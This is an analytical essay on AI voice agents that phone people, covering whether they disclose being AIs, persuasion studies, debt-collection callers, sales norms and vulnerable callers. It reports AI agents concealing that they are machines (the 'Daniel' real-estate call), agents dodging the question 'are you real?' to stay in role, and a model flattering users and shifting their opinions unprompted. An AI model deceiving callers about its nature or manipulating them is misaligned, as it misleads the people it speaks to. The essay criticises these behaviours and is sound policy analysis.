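### What early disclosure costs the company

Companies have a financial reason not to tell customers that they are talking to an AI. For *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues worked with a financial services company in Asia that phoned more than 6,200 customers to sell them a loan renewal. They randomly assigned each customer to a human worker or a chatbot with a female voice. The customers had good credit and had repaid 11 of 12 monthly instalments, and the offer lasted 24 hours (Leeuwis, *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?*). The human callers came from the top and bottom fifths of the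 company's sales staff. The chatbot told some customers what it was, at one of three points in the call. When it didn't, 97 percent of customers failed to notice that they were talking to a machine.

The table sets the undisclosed chatbot's purchase rate at 100.

| Caller | When the customer learned of the chatbot | Relative purchase rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Never | 100 |
| Proficient worker | Not applicable | About 100 |
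| Inexperienced worker | Not applicable | About 25 |
| Chatbot | Before the conversation | About 20 |
| Chatbot | After the conversation | Lower than after the decision |
| Chatbot | After the customer had decided | Close to 100 |

More than 56 percent of customers hung up after the early disclosure, but hang-ups explain only part of the lost sales. If 44 percent stayed on the line and sales still fell by 80 percent, those who stayed bought at most about half as often as customers who didn't know they were talking to an AI. The people who stayed were probably more interested in the loan to begin with, so the disclosure may have put them off even more than this comparison shows.

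A rule like Utah's relies on consumers to ask whether they are talking to an AI. The experiment also shows a weakness in this approach, since hardly anyone in the undisclosed group had a reason to ask.

Leeuwis, writing for marketers, recommends telling customers that they are talking to an AI only after they have decided whether to buy. That is good advice for maximising sales, but it gives customers the information too late to use in their decision. In the EU, it would also break the requirement to disclose the AI by the first interaction. If a company discovers that a customer bought something without knowing about the AI, it should tell the customer and offer to cancel the sale.

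The size of the loss may have changed since 2019. Luo and colleagues found that experience with AI reduced the effect, and Leeuwis reports that early disclosure raised sales among customers who already used AI apps. Far more people use AI now, but people have also had more unwanted AI calls, which could make them quicker to hang up.

### When the call is useful to the person

Disclosure did much less harm when the caller was offering work. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* describes an experiment in which a truck-sharing platform's chatbot called 11,000 drivers, who were randomly assigned to different versions of the call. Opening with a disclosure lowered the chance of a response by about 11 percent. Adding filler words and interjections, such as "um", raised it by 5.6 percent and made conversations 24.9 percent longer. Results still improved when the chatbot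 both disclosed that it was an AI and used the fillers.

The difference between 11 and 80 percent could have causes other than the value of the call. One experiment counted responses and the other counted purchases, and the drivers already dealt with the platform. It is still plausible that people mind a machine less when it has something they want.

A study of job interviews supports the same conclusion. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, reports that the firm randomised 67,056 eligible applications. Of these, 53,660 went directly to either a human interviewer or a voice agent, and the remaining applicants could choose between the two. Human recruiters then assessed every interview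 and decided whom to hire.

Applicants interviewed by the agent were 12 percent more likely to receive an offer, 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to still be there after 30 days. They rated the interview about as highly as those who spoke to a human did. Professional recruiters had predicted that the agent would do worse. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the new workers were no less productive. They attribute the result to more consistent interviews, which collected more information relevant to hiring.

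Almost four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer, possibly because it was more convenient, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. However, applicants found it less natural, technical problems disrupted about 7 percent of its interviews, and recruiters took roughly twice as long to review its notes.

The results show that a company can be open about a voice agent and still get people to talk to it. The agent was called Anna AI, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), and anyone choosing between an AI and a human plainly knew what they were choosing. But the study didn't test the effect of disclosure, because it didn't compare applicants who knew about the AI with others who didn't. The applicants also wanted a job, and might have hung up on the same agent if it had been selling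 loans.

Some people may even prefer to know that no human is listening. Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business describes online shopping experiments in which more than 80 percent of people who imagined buying diarrhoea medicine preferred a pharmacy with a chatbot to one with a human pharmacist. That choice was hypothetical and in text, and a phone call about the same problem feels less anonymous. Still, callers to a sexual health clinic might be more open if the agent says at the start that it is an AI.

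### Is the reluctance a prejudice?

Luo and colleagues attribute the lost sales to how customers perceived the chatbot. Those who knew they were talking to a chatbot thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it sold as well as the company's best salespeople when customers didn't know. The recruiters' wrong forecasts are further evidence that people underrate competent machines. If customers turn down a good service only because a machine provides it, a disclosure rule makes them worse off.

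That argument depends on what the machine is competent at. The loan experiment measured how well the chatbot sold loans, not whether the loans left customers better off. A borrower who hangs up on an offer that expires in 24 hours may have made a sensible decision. The argument is stronger for a clinic that phones after an operation, because a patient who hangs up could miss symptoms that need urgent attention. Even then, the clinic can explain why the agent is calling and offer another way to get the advice, rather than let the patient think a nurse is on the line.

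If more than half of customers hang up when they learn that they are talking to an AI, the information clearly matters to them, and the company profits by withholding it. This is the best answer to those who ask why companies should disclose an AI when they don't disclose that a human agent is new, reads from a script or earns a commission.

Knowing that they are talking to an AI also affects how people behave during the call. In the trucking experiment, drivers were more likely to reveal information to a chatbot that used fillers and interjections. Someone who tells a friendly stranger about a sick child or a missed payment may be relying on that stranger's sympathy and discretion, and might say less if they knew they were also talking to a company's recording system.

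Concealment also makes people trust other callers less. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a call to a Brisbane radio host. The caller introduced itself as "Daniel" and tried to discuss a property sale. By the host's account, it didn't disclose at first that it was an AI or that it was recording, and it took her several minutes to realise that Daniel wasn't a person.

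Calls like this could lead people to stop answering the phone or to doubt genuine callers. The centre also warns that people whose speech differs from the norm may be suspected of being machines. A company that hides that its agent is an AI keeps the extra sales, while every business and clinic that uses a telephone shares the damage to trust. That favours a legal duty to disclose over voluntary promises, since an honest company would otherwise lose customers to competitors that stay silent.

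### Should an AI voice sound robotic?

In 2025, security expert Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan proposed a different kind of disclosure. They want every AI voice to pass through a ring modulator, the device that gave robots their buzzing voices in old television programmes. It multiplies the voice by a low-pitched tone, so a 500-hertz component of the voice and a 50-hertz tone produce components at 450 and 550 hertz. They suggest a tone of 30 to 80 hertz and a minimum strength of about 20 percent, so that the words stay clear but the voice sounds artificial.

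A spoken notice lasts a few seconds, and people often talk over the start of a call. The buzz would continue for as long as the agent spoke, so someone who joined late would hear it too. It works in any language and takes very little computing power. It should also remain audible over a phone line, because the frequencies it adds are close to those in the original voice.

The most serious problem is that scammers can leave the modulator out, and if people learn that AI voices buzz, they will trust a scammer's natural-sounding clone more. Scammers won't give a spoken notice either, but people are less likely to treat its absence as proof that they are talking to a human.

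The sound could also mislead people about disabled callers. Some speech devices already sound mechanical, and a receptionist trained to associate that sound with AI might hang up on the user. Callers with hearing loss could find modulated speech harder to follow, particularly on a bad line. The trucking experiment suggests that companies would also resist using a robotic voice, since it rewarded the chatbot for sounding more human.

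Listeners also can't tell from a robotic sound whom the agent represents. The European Commission considers distinctive tones useful, especially for people with impaired vision, but not sufficient without words. For now, the better rule is to require a spoken notice and let companies add a recognisable sound. Schneier and Raghavan's idea is worth testing first on personal assistants, where users can turn the effect off, to measure whether it changes how well people understand the speech and how attached they become to the voice.

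### The first few seconds

The opening sentence should leave no doubt that the speaker is a machine. The European Commission considers general references to an "assistant" too ambiguous, and it takes the same view of statements that only describe the technology. The openings in this table are invented.

| Opening | What the listener learns |
|---|---|
| "Hi, it's Daniel, your property assistant." | Nothing about AI, because the name and the job both suit a human |
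| "I'm a virtual assistant calling for Ana Ruiz." | Whom the call is for, but some people work as virtual assistants |
| "This service uses large language models." | That some software is involved, perhaps in the background |
| "I'm an AI, calling for Ana Ruiz to move her appointment." | What is speaking, for whom and why |

The last opening is 11 words long and takes under five seconds to say. It also gives the listener a reason to stay on the line, which might have helped the chatbot in the loan experiment. When a child might answer, "I'm a computer, not a person" is clearer than "AI".

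A human first name isn't necessarily deceptive, and some callers find it easier to talk to an agent that has one. But the agent shouldn't give only a human first name. A name like "Anna AI" is better than one like "Daniel" because the agent discloses that it is an AI each time it says its name.

People often say "Hello? Who's this?" over the first words of a call. If the disclosure doesn't play in full, the system should treat it as undelivered, as it would a missed safety warning, and the agent should repeat it before asking for anything.

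On a three-minute call to book a table, a reminder every minute that the caller is talking to an AI would be irritating, and people would stop listening to it. The agent should repeat the notice when a new person comes on the line, after a long hold, or before giving advice that someone may act on. For example, an agent going through treatment options could say, "I'm an AI, so please check this with your doctor." A company should also have the agent repeat the notice if its role changes from answering questions to selling something, because the listener may want to reconsider what they reveal.

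### Calls on someone's behalf

Several companies now offer what Duplex demonstrated in 2018. Grok, xAI's assistant, can call US numbers, wait on hold and negotiate bills. According to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* (2026), the user must approve each call and can follow a live transcript, join the conversation or end it.

Under Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms*, each call includes a notice that it comes from a virtual assistant acting for the customer, and the customer may not turn off or change the notice. Building the notice into the product is the right approach, because a user who fears that a restaurant will hang up has a reason to remove it. However, "AI assistant" would be clearer than "virtual assistant". The terms also make the customer legally responsible for the call and allow calls only to people who have agreed to be contacted. Many users are unlikely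 to check for that agreement before having the assistant phone a dentist.

Grok used to call from temporary numbers but can now show the user's own verified number, which helps the business see whom the call is for. But a dentist's receptionist who recognises a patient's number will expect to hear the patient, so the agent has to say that it is an AI before anything else. If the user is reading along, the agent should mention that too, because the receptionist may speak differently knowing that the patient is following the call.

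People may respond badly to an AI caller even when it clearly discloses what it is. Kim (2026), in *"회사로 사람 아닌 게 전화를 걸어왔습니다"…채용담당자가 놀란 이유*, reports a post by a South Korean recruiter who had texted applicants interview invitations. An agent phoned, immediately announced that it was an applicant's AI assistant and asked whether the interview could be moved. The recruiter was flustered and at first didn't understand what was happening, but agreed that rescheduling was possible. The agent said it would tell the applicant. Afterwards, the recruiter felt that the applicant had made a poor impression by not bothering to phone a prospective employer themselves.

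Other commenters on the post disagreed. Some thought employers should get used to such calls, or should see the applicant as someone who uses AI well. Another said they had asked an agent to have the person call directly, for privacy reasons, but it kept repeating its question.

The disclosure worked in the recruiter's case, even though it hurt the applicant. The recruiter knew that an AI was calling and was entitled to form an opinion about that, even though the opinion may have been unfair. The risk should fall on the applicant, who chose to use the agent. An assistant app can warn users before a call where a personal approach may matter, such as one to an employer or a grieving relative. If the person who answers wants to deal with the user directly, the agent should agree, take a message and end the call.

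Sometimes the user is misled about whether an AI is making the call. In September 2026, Meta announced that its agent, Muse, could phone businesses. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*, found that the company was testing a version that handed some requests to people in call centres. One employee reported that a tester learned only after the call that a human had made it, and was worried about information they had shared because they assumed an AI was calling. Other employees asked Meta to make the feature optional or not to release it in that form. It isn't clear how many calls humans made.

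Duplex had relied on people too. Google told The New York Times in 2019 that human callers started about a quarter of its calls.

When one of Meta's human agents calls a restaurant, the restaurant isn't deceived about talking to an AI, but the user who made the request may wrongly think an AI is handling it. Article 50(1) covers people who deal with an AI, not people who wrongly think they do. But the user has a similar reason for wanting to know, since someone may be willing to give the details of a medical appointment to software but not to a stranger in a call centre. The app should therefore tell the user before it passes a request to a human, and should let them refuse.

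### When someone asks

If a person asks whether they are talking to a machine, the agent should answer in its first word or two: "Yes, I'm an AI." The EU and Utah both require an honest answer, and it is hard to think of an ordinary business call that would justify a false one. "I'm Daniel from the sales team" is in practice a false answer, even if the company scripted it.

An agent can fail to disclose that it is an AI even if no one told it to lie. Jean Burgess, a researcher at the ADM+S Centre, points out that a company's instructions may tell the model to stay in role and steer the conversation back to the sale. An agent with those instructions may treat "Are you real?" as a distraction. The developer should make answering that question a higher priority than staying in role, and add a check outside the text model. For example, a simple detector can look for the question in the transcript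 and trigger a recorded answer.

Developers should test several ways of asking whether the agent is an AI. People ask "Is this a recording?", "Am I talking to a human?" and "You're not one of those bots, are you?", and a model can easily answer the last one with a polite "no". The speech recogniser may also mistranscribe the question. If the system is unsure whether the person asked, the agent should say it is an AI anyway, because this takes two seconds and avoids deceiving someone who did ask.

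Some callers don't ask whether they are talking to an AI, but show that they think the agent is human. They may ask what the weather is like at its office, or apologise for keeping it late at work. The European Commission expects disclosure when it is reasonable to assume that someone is confused about whether they are dealing with an AI. The agent can correct the caller without embarrassing them: "That's kind, but I'm an AI, so you're not keeping me late. What was the order number?"

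## Persuasion in spoken calls

Someone who knows that an AI is calling can still agree to something they later regret. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A phone call leaves people little time to inspect what they hear, so the same sales pitch may work differently aloud than on a screen.

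### What speech adds

| Feature of a call | How it could help a seller | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No chance to reread | The customer misses or forgets a condition | Argued |
| Pressure to answer at once | The customer says yes before thinking it through | Researchers have measured how fast people reply, but the effect on what they agree to is argued |
| Politeness | Hanging up on a friendly voice feels rude | Argued, and possibly weaker with a machine |
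| An adjustable voice | The company can choose the tone that sells best | Partly measured |

In the 2019 loan experiment, politeness didn't stop more than half of the customers from hanging up once the chatbot disclosed what it was. But those who stay on the line may resist persuasion less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote every reply, but some people believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued less and moved further towards its view, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change a machine's mind.

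*The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025) reports that giving a synthetic Mandarin voice an emotional tone raised the share of listeners who chose the option it promoted from 27.2 to 81.8 percent. An exaggerated tone worked less well, and in one question-answering test the emotional voice lowered trust. All listeners heard the same settings, so the study didn't test a voice that adapts to each person. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that secretly adapted to each person's bodily signals and found an effect on persuasion, but in only 96 conversations, and the experiment couldn't explain how the sensing worked. A sales voice that adjusts to each customer is plausible, but its effect is still speculative.

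### Champion debaters against an AI that wrote

The best evidence that AI can out-persuade experts comes from text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes without being told which, and rated the proposal again. The table shows how much more the AI changed their ratings than the humans did.

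| Human persuaders | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and length | 0.0 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

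Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it delivered. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was making things up, even with the text in front of them, so being able to reread may protect people less than we might hope.

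Speech would remove much of this advantage. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and most callers would interrupt, while a debater can say 54 words in about 22 seconds. If both sides talk at the same speed, the AI's lead over a skilled human should shrink. This is an inference, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that spoken conversation differs from text in other ways too.

The AI's effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. That is reassuring about politics but less so about sales, because a customer who signs a two-year contract is still bound by it after the persuasion wears off.

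### When the AI speaks

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion in spoken conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 616 people in Britain either to talk with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes or to record their own views. They told some versions of the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far or not far enough, and gave another version no position, but they did not tell any version to persuade.

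On an 11-point scale, the "not far enough" version moved people 0.96 points towards its position compared with the recording group, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points towards its own. The version with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". A company's agent could therefore influence callers' views on a subject without anyone asking it to.

In at least 87 percent of conversations in each group, the model flattered people or softened its disagreement so much that it hardly challenged them. This had no detectable link with how far their opinions moved, but it made people feel that the AI agreed with them, and they rated the AI as more persuasive. Callers may therefore be poor judges of whether an agent influenced them. The study covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and measured opinions only right after the conversation.

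It also had no text group, and direct comparisons of voice with text are scarce:

- *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that a language model changed people's views in both forms. But only 24 people used audio, and they could see a transcript, so they weren't relying on memory as a caller must.
- In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice a low persuasion risk and its text a medium one, but tested them by different methods. Spoken conversations with the model shifted opinions 65 percent as much as conversations with a human.
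- The four-week ChatGPT experiment by Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), did compare the two directly, but on emotion. People who typed revealed more about themselves than people who spoke.

None of this supports the common assumption that a voice persuades better than text. The evidence that conversation itself helps persuade is firmer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that written AI conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message. By analogy, a voice agent that answers objections should sell better than a recorded robocall.

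### Open and hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for a single openly persuasive conversation.

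This doesn't mean that hiding a motive makes an argument weaker, because the hidden version had to wait for the topic to come up, while the open conversation was about nothing else. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation. This is less reassuring for sales calls, where the company chooses the subject and the moment, and the customer's main defence is to hang up.

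Evidence is mixed on whether stating its purpose makes a seller less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a card, shown before the chat, that disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade and reproduced its instructions. The card made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested. *Just the Facts* (2026) gave people a similar warning before conversations about conspiracy theories and found no detectable loss of persuasion, but removing the AI's facts and counterarguments made it much less persuasive.

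The closest comparison comes from shopping experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), where 61.2 percent of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it. More than half still did when told beforehand that the chatbot would promote it, but the figure dropped to 40.7 percent when the chatbot had to conceal its intent. These experiments were in writing, but they suggest that a seller with a good offer can be open about selling it.

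Customers have reason to want that openness. People in the United States and Britain saw political outreach as a greater threat to their freedom when it aimed to persuade them, according to *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026).

### Debt-collection calls

Getting people to pay a bill they would rather avoid is harder than selling them something they may want. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied debt collection at a large Chinese online lender, using late payments from 2021 and 2022. The lender's AI callers recognised speech, sorted each answer into one of seven categories and replied from a script in an obviously synthetic voice. They usually asked for payment within two hours. They might also suggest borrowing from family, or mention contacting the borrower's "emergency contacts", typically parents and colleagues.

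The lender's rules created two experiments. AI kept calling almost all borrowers who owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less, while humans took over slightly larger debts by the sixth day. Borrowers just above and below that line are otherwise similar, so a jump in repayment at the line reflects who was calling. The lender also randomly selected some borrowers with larger debts. Humans called half of them throughout, and AI called the other half on days 2 to 5 before humans took over.

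Choi and colleagues measured repayments as a share of the overdue amount, giving less weight to later payments. On the small debts, AI collected 9 percentage points less than humans after a month and about 5 points less after a year. In the randomised group, the gap reached 12 points by day 5. It shrank to 2 points by day 10, after humans had taken over, and to 0.8 by day 30, but barely narrowed over the next 11 months. Borrowers who had first heard from an AI were also 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each of their next 12 payments.

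Human callers phoned more often, so the team also compared only the first call that each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human. But the AI's calls were 31 seconds shorter, the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower, and those who promised were less likely to keep their word. Choi and colleagues suggest that a promise to a machine feels less binding because people feel less shame or don't think they owe a machine anything.

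A current voice agent would handle the conversation far better than that script did. But it might not fix the problem of promises, because a fluent agent that discloses it is an AI is still a machine. Language models can also be too soft. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that they conceded more than human negotiators did. Higher repayment isn't always good for the borrower, who may have promised money they need for rent.

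AI does better when the customer is already interested. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial the company Javo ran of its own sales agent, in chats on shopping sites that customers had chosen to visit. Of the visitors who engaged with the agent, 11.26 percent bought something, compared with 11.20 percent for human staff.

### Rules against pressure

Developers' own policies restrict persuasion before any consumer law applies. OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services to manipulate or deceive people or to exploit their vulnerabilities. Anthropic's constitution, its public statement of how its Claude models should behave, says Claude shouldn't manipulate users against their interests, even if a business tells it to. Its examples include false urgency, threats and exploiting emotions. The constitution allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant.

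Consumer law mostly applies the same way whether the seller is a person or a machine. In the United States, the main rules for sales calls are the ban on deceptive practices and the FTC's Telemarketing Sales Rule, which exempts some industries and calls.

| Conduct on a sales call | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding that the call is about a sale | The seller must promptly disclose who it is and that it is selling | The seller must give its identity and commercial purpose at the start |
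| Leaving out an important condition | The seller must disclose the cost and material restrictions before the customer agrees to pay | Unlawful if it could change the customer's decision |
| Inventing a deadline | Deceptive | Banned outright when used to rush a decision |
| Threats or harassment | Banned | Banned as an aggressive practice |
| Regret after the call | No general federal right to cancel | Usually 14 days to withdraw from a new contract |

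The EU's AI Act also bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's age, disability or economic situation, but only where significant harm is at least reasonably likely. Pushing someone who is already in debt into another loan might meet that threshold, while selling an overpriced broadband contract rarely would.

US law is stricter about debt collection, though the federal statute mainly covers outside collectors, not companies collecting their own debts. A collector who calls more than seven times in seven days about one debt is presumed to be breaking the law, whereas the Chinese lender's AI called almost twice a day for up to a year. US collectors also generally can't discuss a debt with the borrower's parents or colleagues, so they couldn't use much of that script.

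### One renewal, four approaches

Suppose a broadband company's agent phones Elena, whose contract is about to end. She pays €30 a month. The company offers her two more years at €24 a month in the first year and €34 in the second. That comes to €696, compared with €720 at her current price, so she would save €24 in total. Elena hesitates and says, "I don't know, I was going to compare a few."

| What the agent replies | A consumer advocate's view | The company's view |
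|---|---|---|
| "Over the two years, you'd pay €24 less than you do now." | Fair, if she also hears both monthly prices | Fair |
| "It's just €24 a month, on a two-year contract." | Deceptive, because she will expect to save €144 | The increase is in the written terms |
| "This price ends when we hang up." (It doesn't.) | A lie that stops her comparing | Indefensible if false, but a real deadline is useful information |
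| "You've been with us nine years. I'd really hate to lose you." | The agent has claimed a feeling to make her feel guilty | Ordinary courtesy that nobody takes literally |

The company is wrong to omit the increase, because Elena can't see the written terms while she decides and the increase wipes out most of the saving. An instruction to tell the truth might not prevent this omission, because every word of the second reply is true. Such instructions do help against outright falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that telling a model to give only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to talk people into conspiracy theories. To make sure the agent mentions conditions like the increase, the developer needs a list of what the customer must hear before she can accept.

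Real deadlines are harder to judge. A company can make "ends when we hang up" true by withdrawing the price after each call, but then the deadline's only purpose is to keep the customer from comparing offers. Elena would, however, want to know about a promotion that ends on Friday for everyone. The agent should state only deadlines that come from the pricing system.

The company is right that the agent can be warm, but the advocate is right to object to the wording. "Thank you for nine years with us" is friendly and true. With "I'd hate to lose you", the agent asks Elena to spare feelings it may not have, and a hesitant person may find that harder to refuse than an argument about price.

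### How the agent should sell

The agent should state its purpose at the start of the call: "I'm an AI from your broadband company, calling to offer you a renewal." The customer can then decide whether to listen before they have spent several minutes on the call out of politeness.

A voice agent should accept a customer's first clear refusal. After "No, thanks," the agent should stop selling, though it may still tell the customer when their contract runs out. If the customer says "I don't know," the agent can reasonably ask what they are unsure about, because they haven't refused. "I want to compare a few" is a request for time, so the agent should stop arguing and offer to send the details.

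The agent should say the price and conditions slowly, one at a time: "It's €24 a month for the first year. Then it's €34 a month for the second. There's a fee if you leave early." It should pause after each one and leave out the long list of selling points, because a stream of claims can persuade people without helping them judge the offer. If the customer accepts, the agent should read the terms back, as it would for any other commitment.

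A written copy gives Elena a chance to reread and compare, which she didn't have on the phone. The price should stay open long enough for her to do that, perhaps a week. In some EU countries, a customer's agreement on such a call is already binding only once she has confirmed it in writing.

Training on recorded sales calls can undo all of this. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes building a sales agent from recordings of human calls, including how sellers handle objections and try to close the sale. If the best sellers in those recordings pushed past two refusals, the agent may learn to do the same. The company should remove such calls from the training data and judge the agent by how many customers still want the contract two weeks later.

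Businesses can fairly object that human salespeople are held to a lower standard. A salesperson may try again after a "no", say they would hate to lose a customer, and leave the paperwork until after the sale. A company whose voice agent accepts a customer's refusal could lose business to a rival with a human call centre.

This reply is partly wrong, because invented deadlines and hidden conditions are unlawful for human sellers too, but the rest has some merit. There is no good evidence that a voice agent is more persuasive on the phone than a skilled salesperson. The written AI lost its advantage when limited to human speed, and the Chinese lender's AI callers did worse than human callers. Superior persuasion is therefore a weak reason for stricter norms.

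Scale is one reason to hold voice agents to stricter norms than human salespeople. A pushy salesperson might reach 50 people in a day, and may feel uneasy about pressing someone who is clearly struggling. One bad instruction to a voice agent can affect every customer the company calls that afternoon. The company can also correct that instruction in minutes, while retraining a call centre takes weeks, so good conduct is easier to achieve with a voice agent. If the difference still seems unfair, the company can hold its human staff to the same norms.

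## Callers in distress, children and older people

The norms for selling depend on a customer like Elena being able to follow a price and say no. The same call would be much harder for her if she had a fever or her husband had died that week. Vulnerability depends on a person's situation as well as their age or health. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, defines a vulnerable customer as someone whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a company doesn't take enough care. In its surveys, about half of British adults have at least one characteristic that could make them vulnerable, such as poor health, a recent bereavement or little money to fall back on.

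A busy voice agent therefore talks to vulnerable people all day, and most of them won't mention it.

### Noticing that something is wrong

The examples in this table are illustrative. Each question or offer is cheap if the agent has guessed wrong.

| Situation | What the agent might hear | What else it could be | What the agent can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden illness | Slurred or broken speech, breathlessness | A lifelong disability, a flight of stairs | "Has your speech or breathing changed today?" |
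| Panic | Fast, repeated phrases | Someone late for a train | "I'm listening. What's happening right now?" |
| Grief | "My husband used to deal with this" | A divorce | "Would you rather do this another day?" |
| Debt | Asking when a payment will leave the account | Careful budgeting | "Would a later date be easier?" |
| Confusion | Answers that don't fit the question | A bad line or a recogniser's mistake | "Let me ask that another way." |
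| Youth | A high voice, talk of school | An adult with a high voice, a teacher | "Is there a grown-up with you?" |
| Hearing difficulty | "What?" after every number | Traffic | "Shall I say it again slowly, or text it?" |

Words are often better evidence than the sound of the voice. A widow who mentions her husband in the past tense tells the agent more than a sigh would. The sound matters most when a caller can't explain, but models handle those cases poorly. Wang and colleagues report that the ParaBridge training described earlier raised the share of replies that took account of slurred speech only from 8 to 15 percent.

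Researchers have also tried to judge suicide risk from the sound of calls. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) cites two studies that separated low-risk from high-risk callers this way, one at an Australian telehealth service and one on a Chinese hotline. Those callers had already phoned for help, whereas few callers to an electricity company's billing line are in crisis, so the same method would raise far more false alarms there for each high-risk caller it found.

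The sound of other people in the room can also be a warning. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang and colleagues had a speaker ask about a sensitive subject, such as a stigmatised diagnosis, while others talked nearby. Gemini 3 Pro took the bystanders into account in 94 percent of its replies, but GPT-4o-Audio in only 8 percent. When someone phones about abuse, the person they fear may be listening, so the agent should ask "Is it safe to talk?", which the caller can answer with one word, and shouldn't send a text message afterwards without permission.

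An agent that ignores slurred speech may miss a stroke, but calling an ambulance for everyone who slurs will humiliate people who have always spoken that way. Asking callers whether their speech has changed today distinguishes most of these cases in a few seconds.

### The stroke patient and the AI receptionist

In 2026, a woman in South Yorkshire who was recovering from a stroke tried to book an appointment with her family doctor, but the practice's AI receptionist, QuantumLoopAI's "Emma", couldn't understand her. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* reports that the stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected her right side. She could hold the phone with only one hand, so she needed the speakerphone, but the agent asked her not to use it. After several attempts, she registered with another practice. Her old practice has since withdrawn the system.

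*AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses* (Corbeels, 2026), citing an opinion piece by the head of a business phone company, adds that she was 71 and tried five times. Neither article quotes the calls, so it is unclear whether the recogniser garbled her words, the endpointing cut her off during pauses, or the text model failed to understand an accurate transcript.

QuantumLoopAI says that Emma is trained on a wide range of accents, that more than 90 percent of patients report an improvement, and that callers can ask for a member of staff at any time. But a spoken request for a human only works if the system recognises it, so this safeguard is least reliable for callers the system struggles to understand. The agent needed a way to transfer the caller to staff without understanding what she said, such as after two failed attempts or when the same number rang back a third time.

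The practice could also have planned for her before she called. Since 2016, the NHS Accessible Information Standard has required practices to identify, record and meet patients' communication needs. A phone system can use such a record to send a patient's calls straight to a person.

Corbeels cautions that the reporting doesn't show how often such failures happen, but more than one person was affected. Healthwatch Rotherham, the local patient watchdog, found that Emma handled regional accents and speech impediments poorly. Cellan-Jones, a technology journalist, describes a London practice that also decided to stop using it.

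Healthwatch Doncaster spent six months asking patients and surgeries across South Yorkshire about computer systems that answer GP phone lines. Its report, *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026), describes a patient in serious pain who phoned because the app had offered her an appointment a week away. The system kept repeating itself and couldn't understand her. She ended up in tears, was told to go to a hospital emergency department, and hung up, but the call counted as answered in the surgery's figures.

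Healthwatch Doncaster acknowledges that people mostly contact a watchdog when something has gone wrong, so its report can't give a failure rate. It also heard from many patients, especially younger ones, who preferred the computer to waiting in a queue. One surgery in Barnsley had a miserable start with its system but would still adopt it again. At the better-run surgeries, someone read the output and corrected mistakes, which is close to a full-time job.

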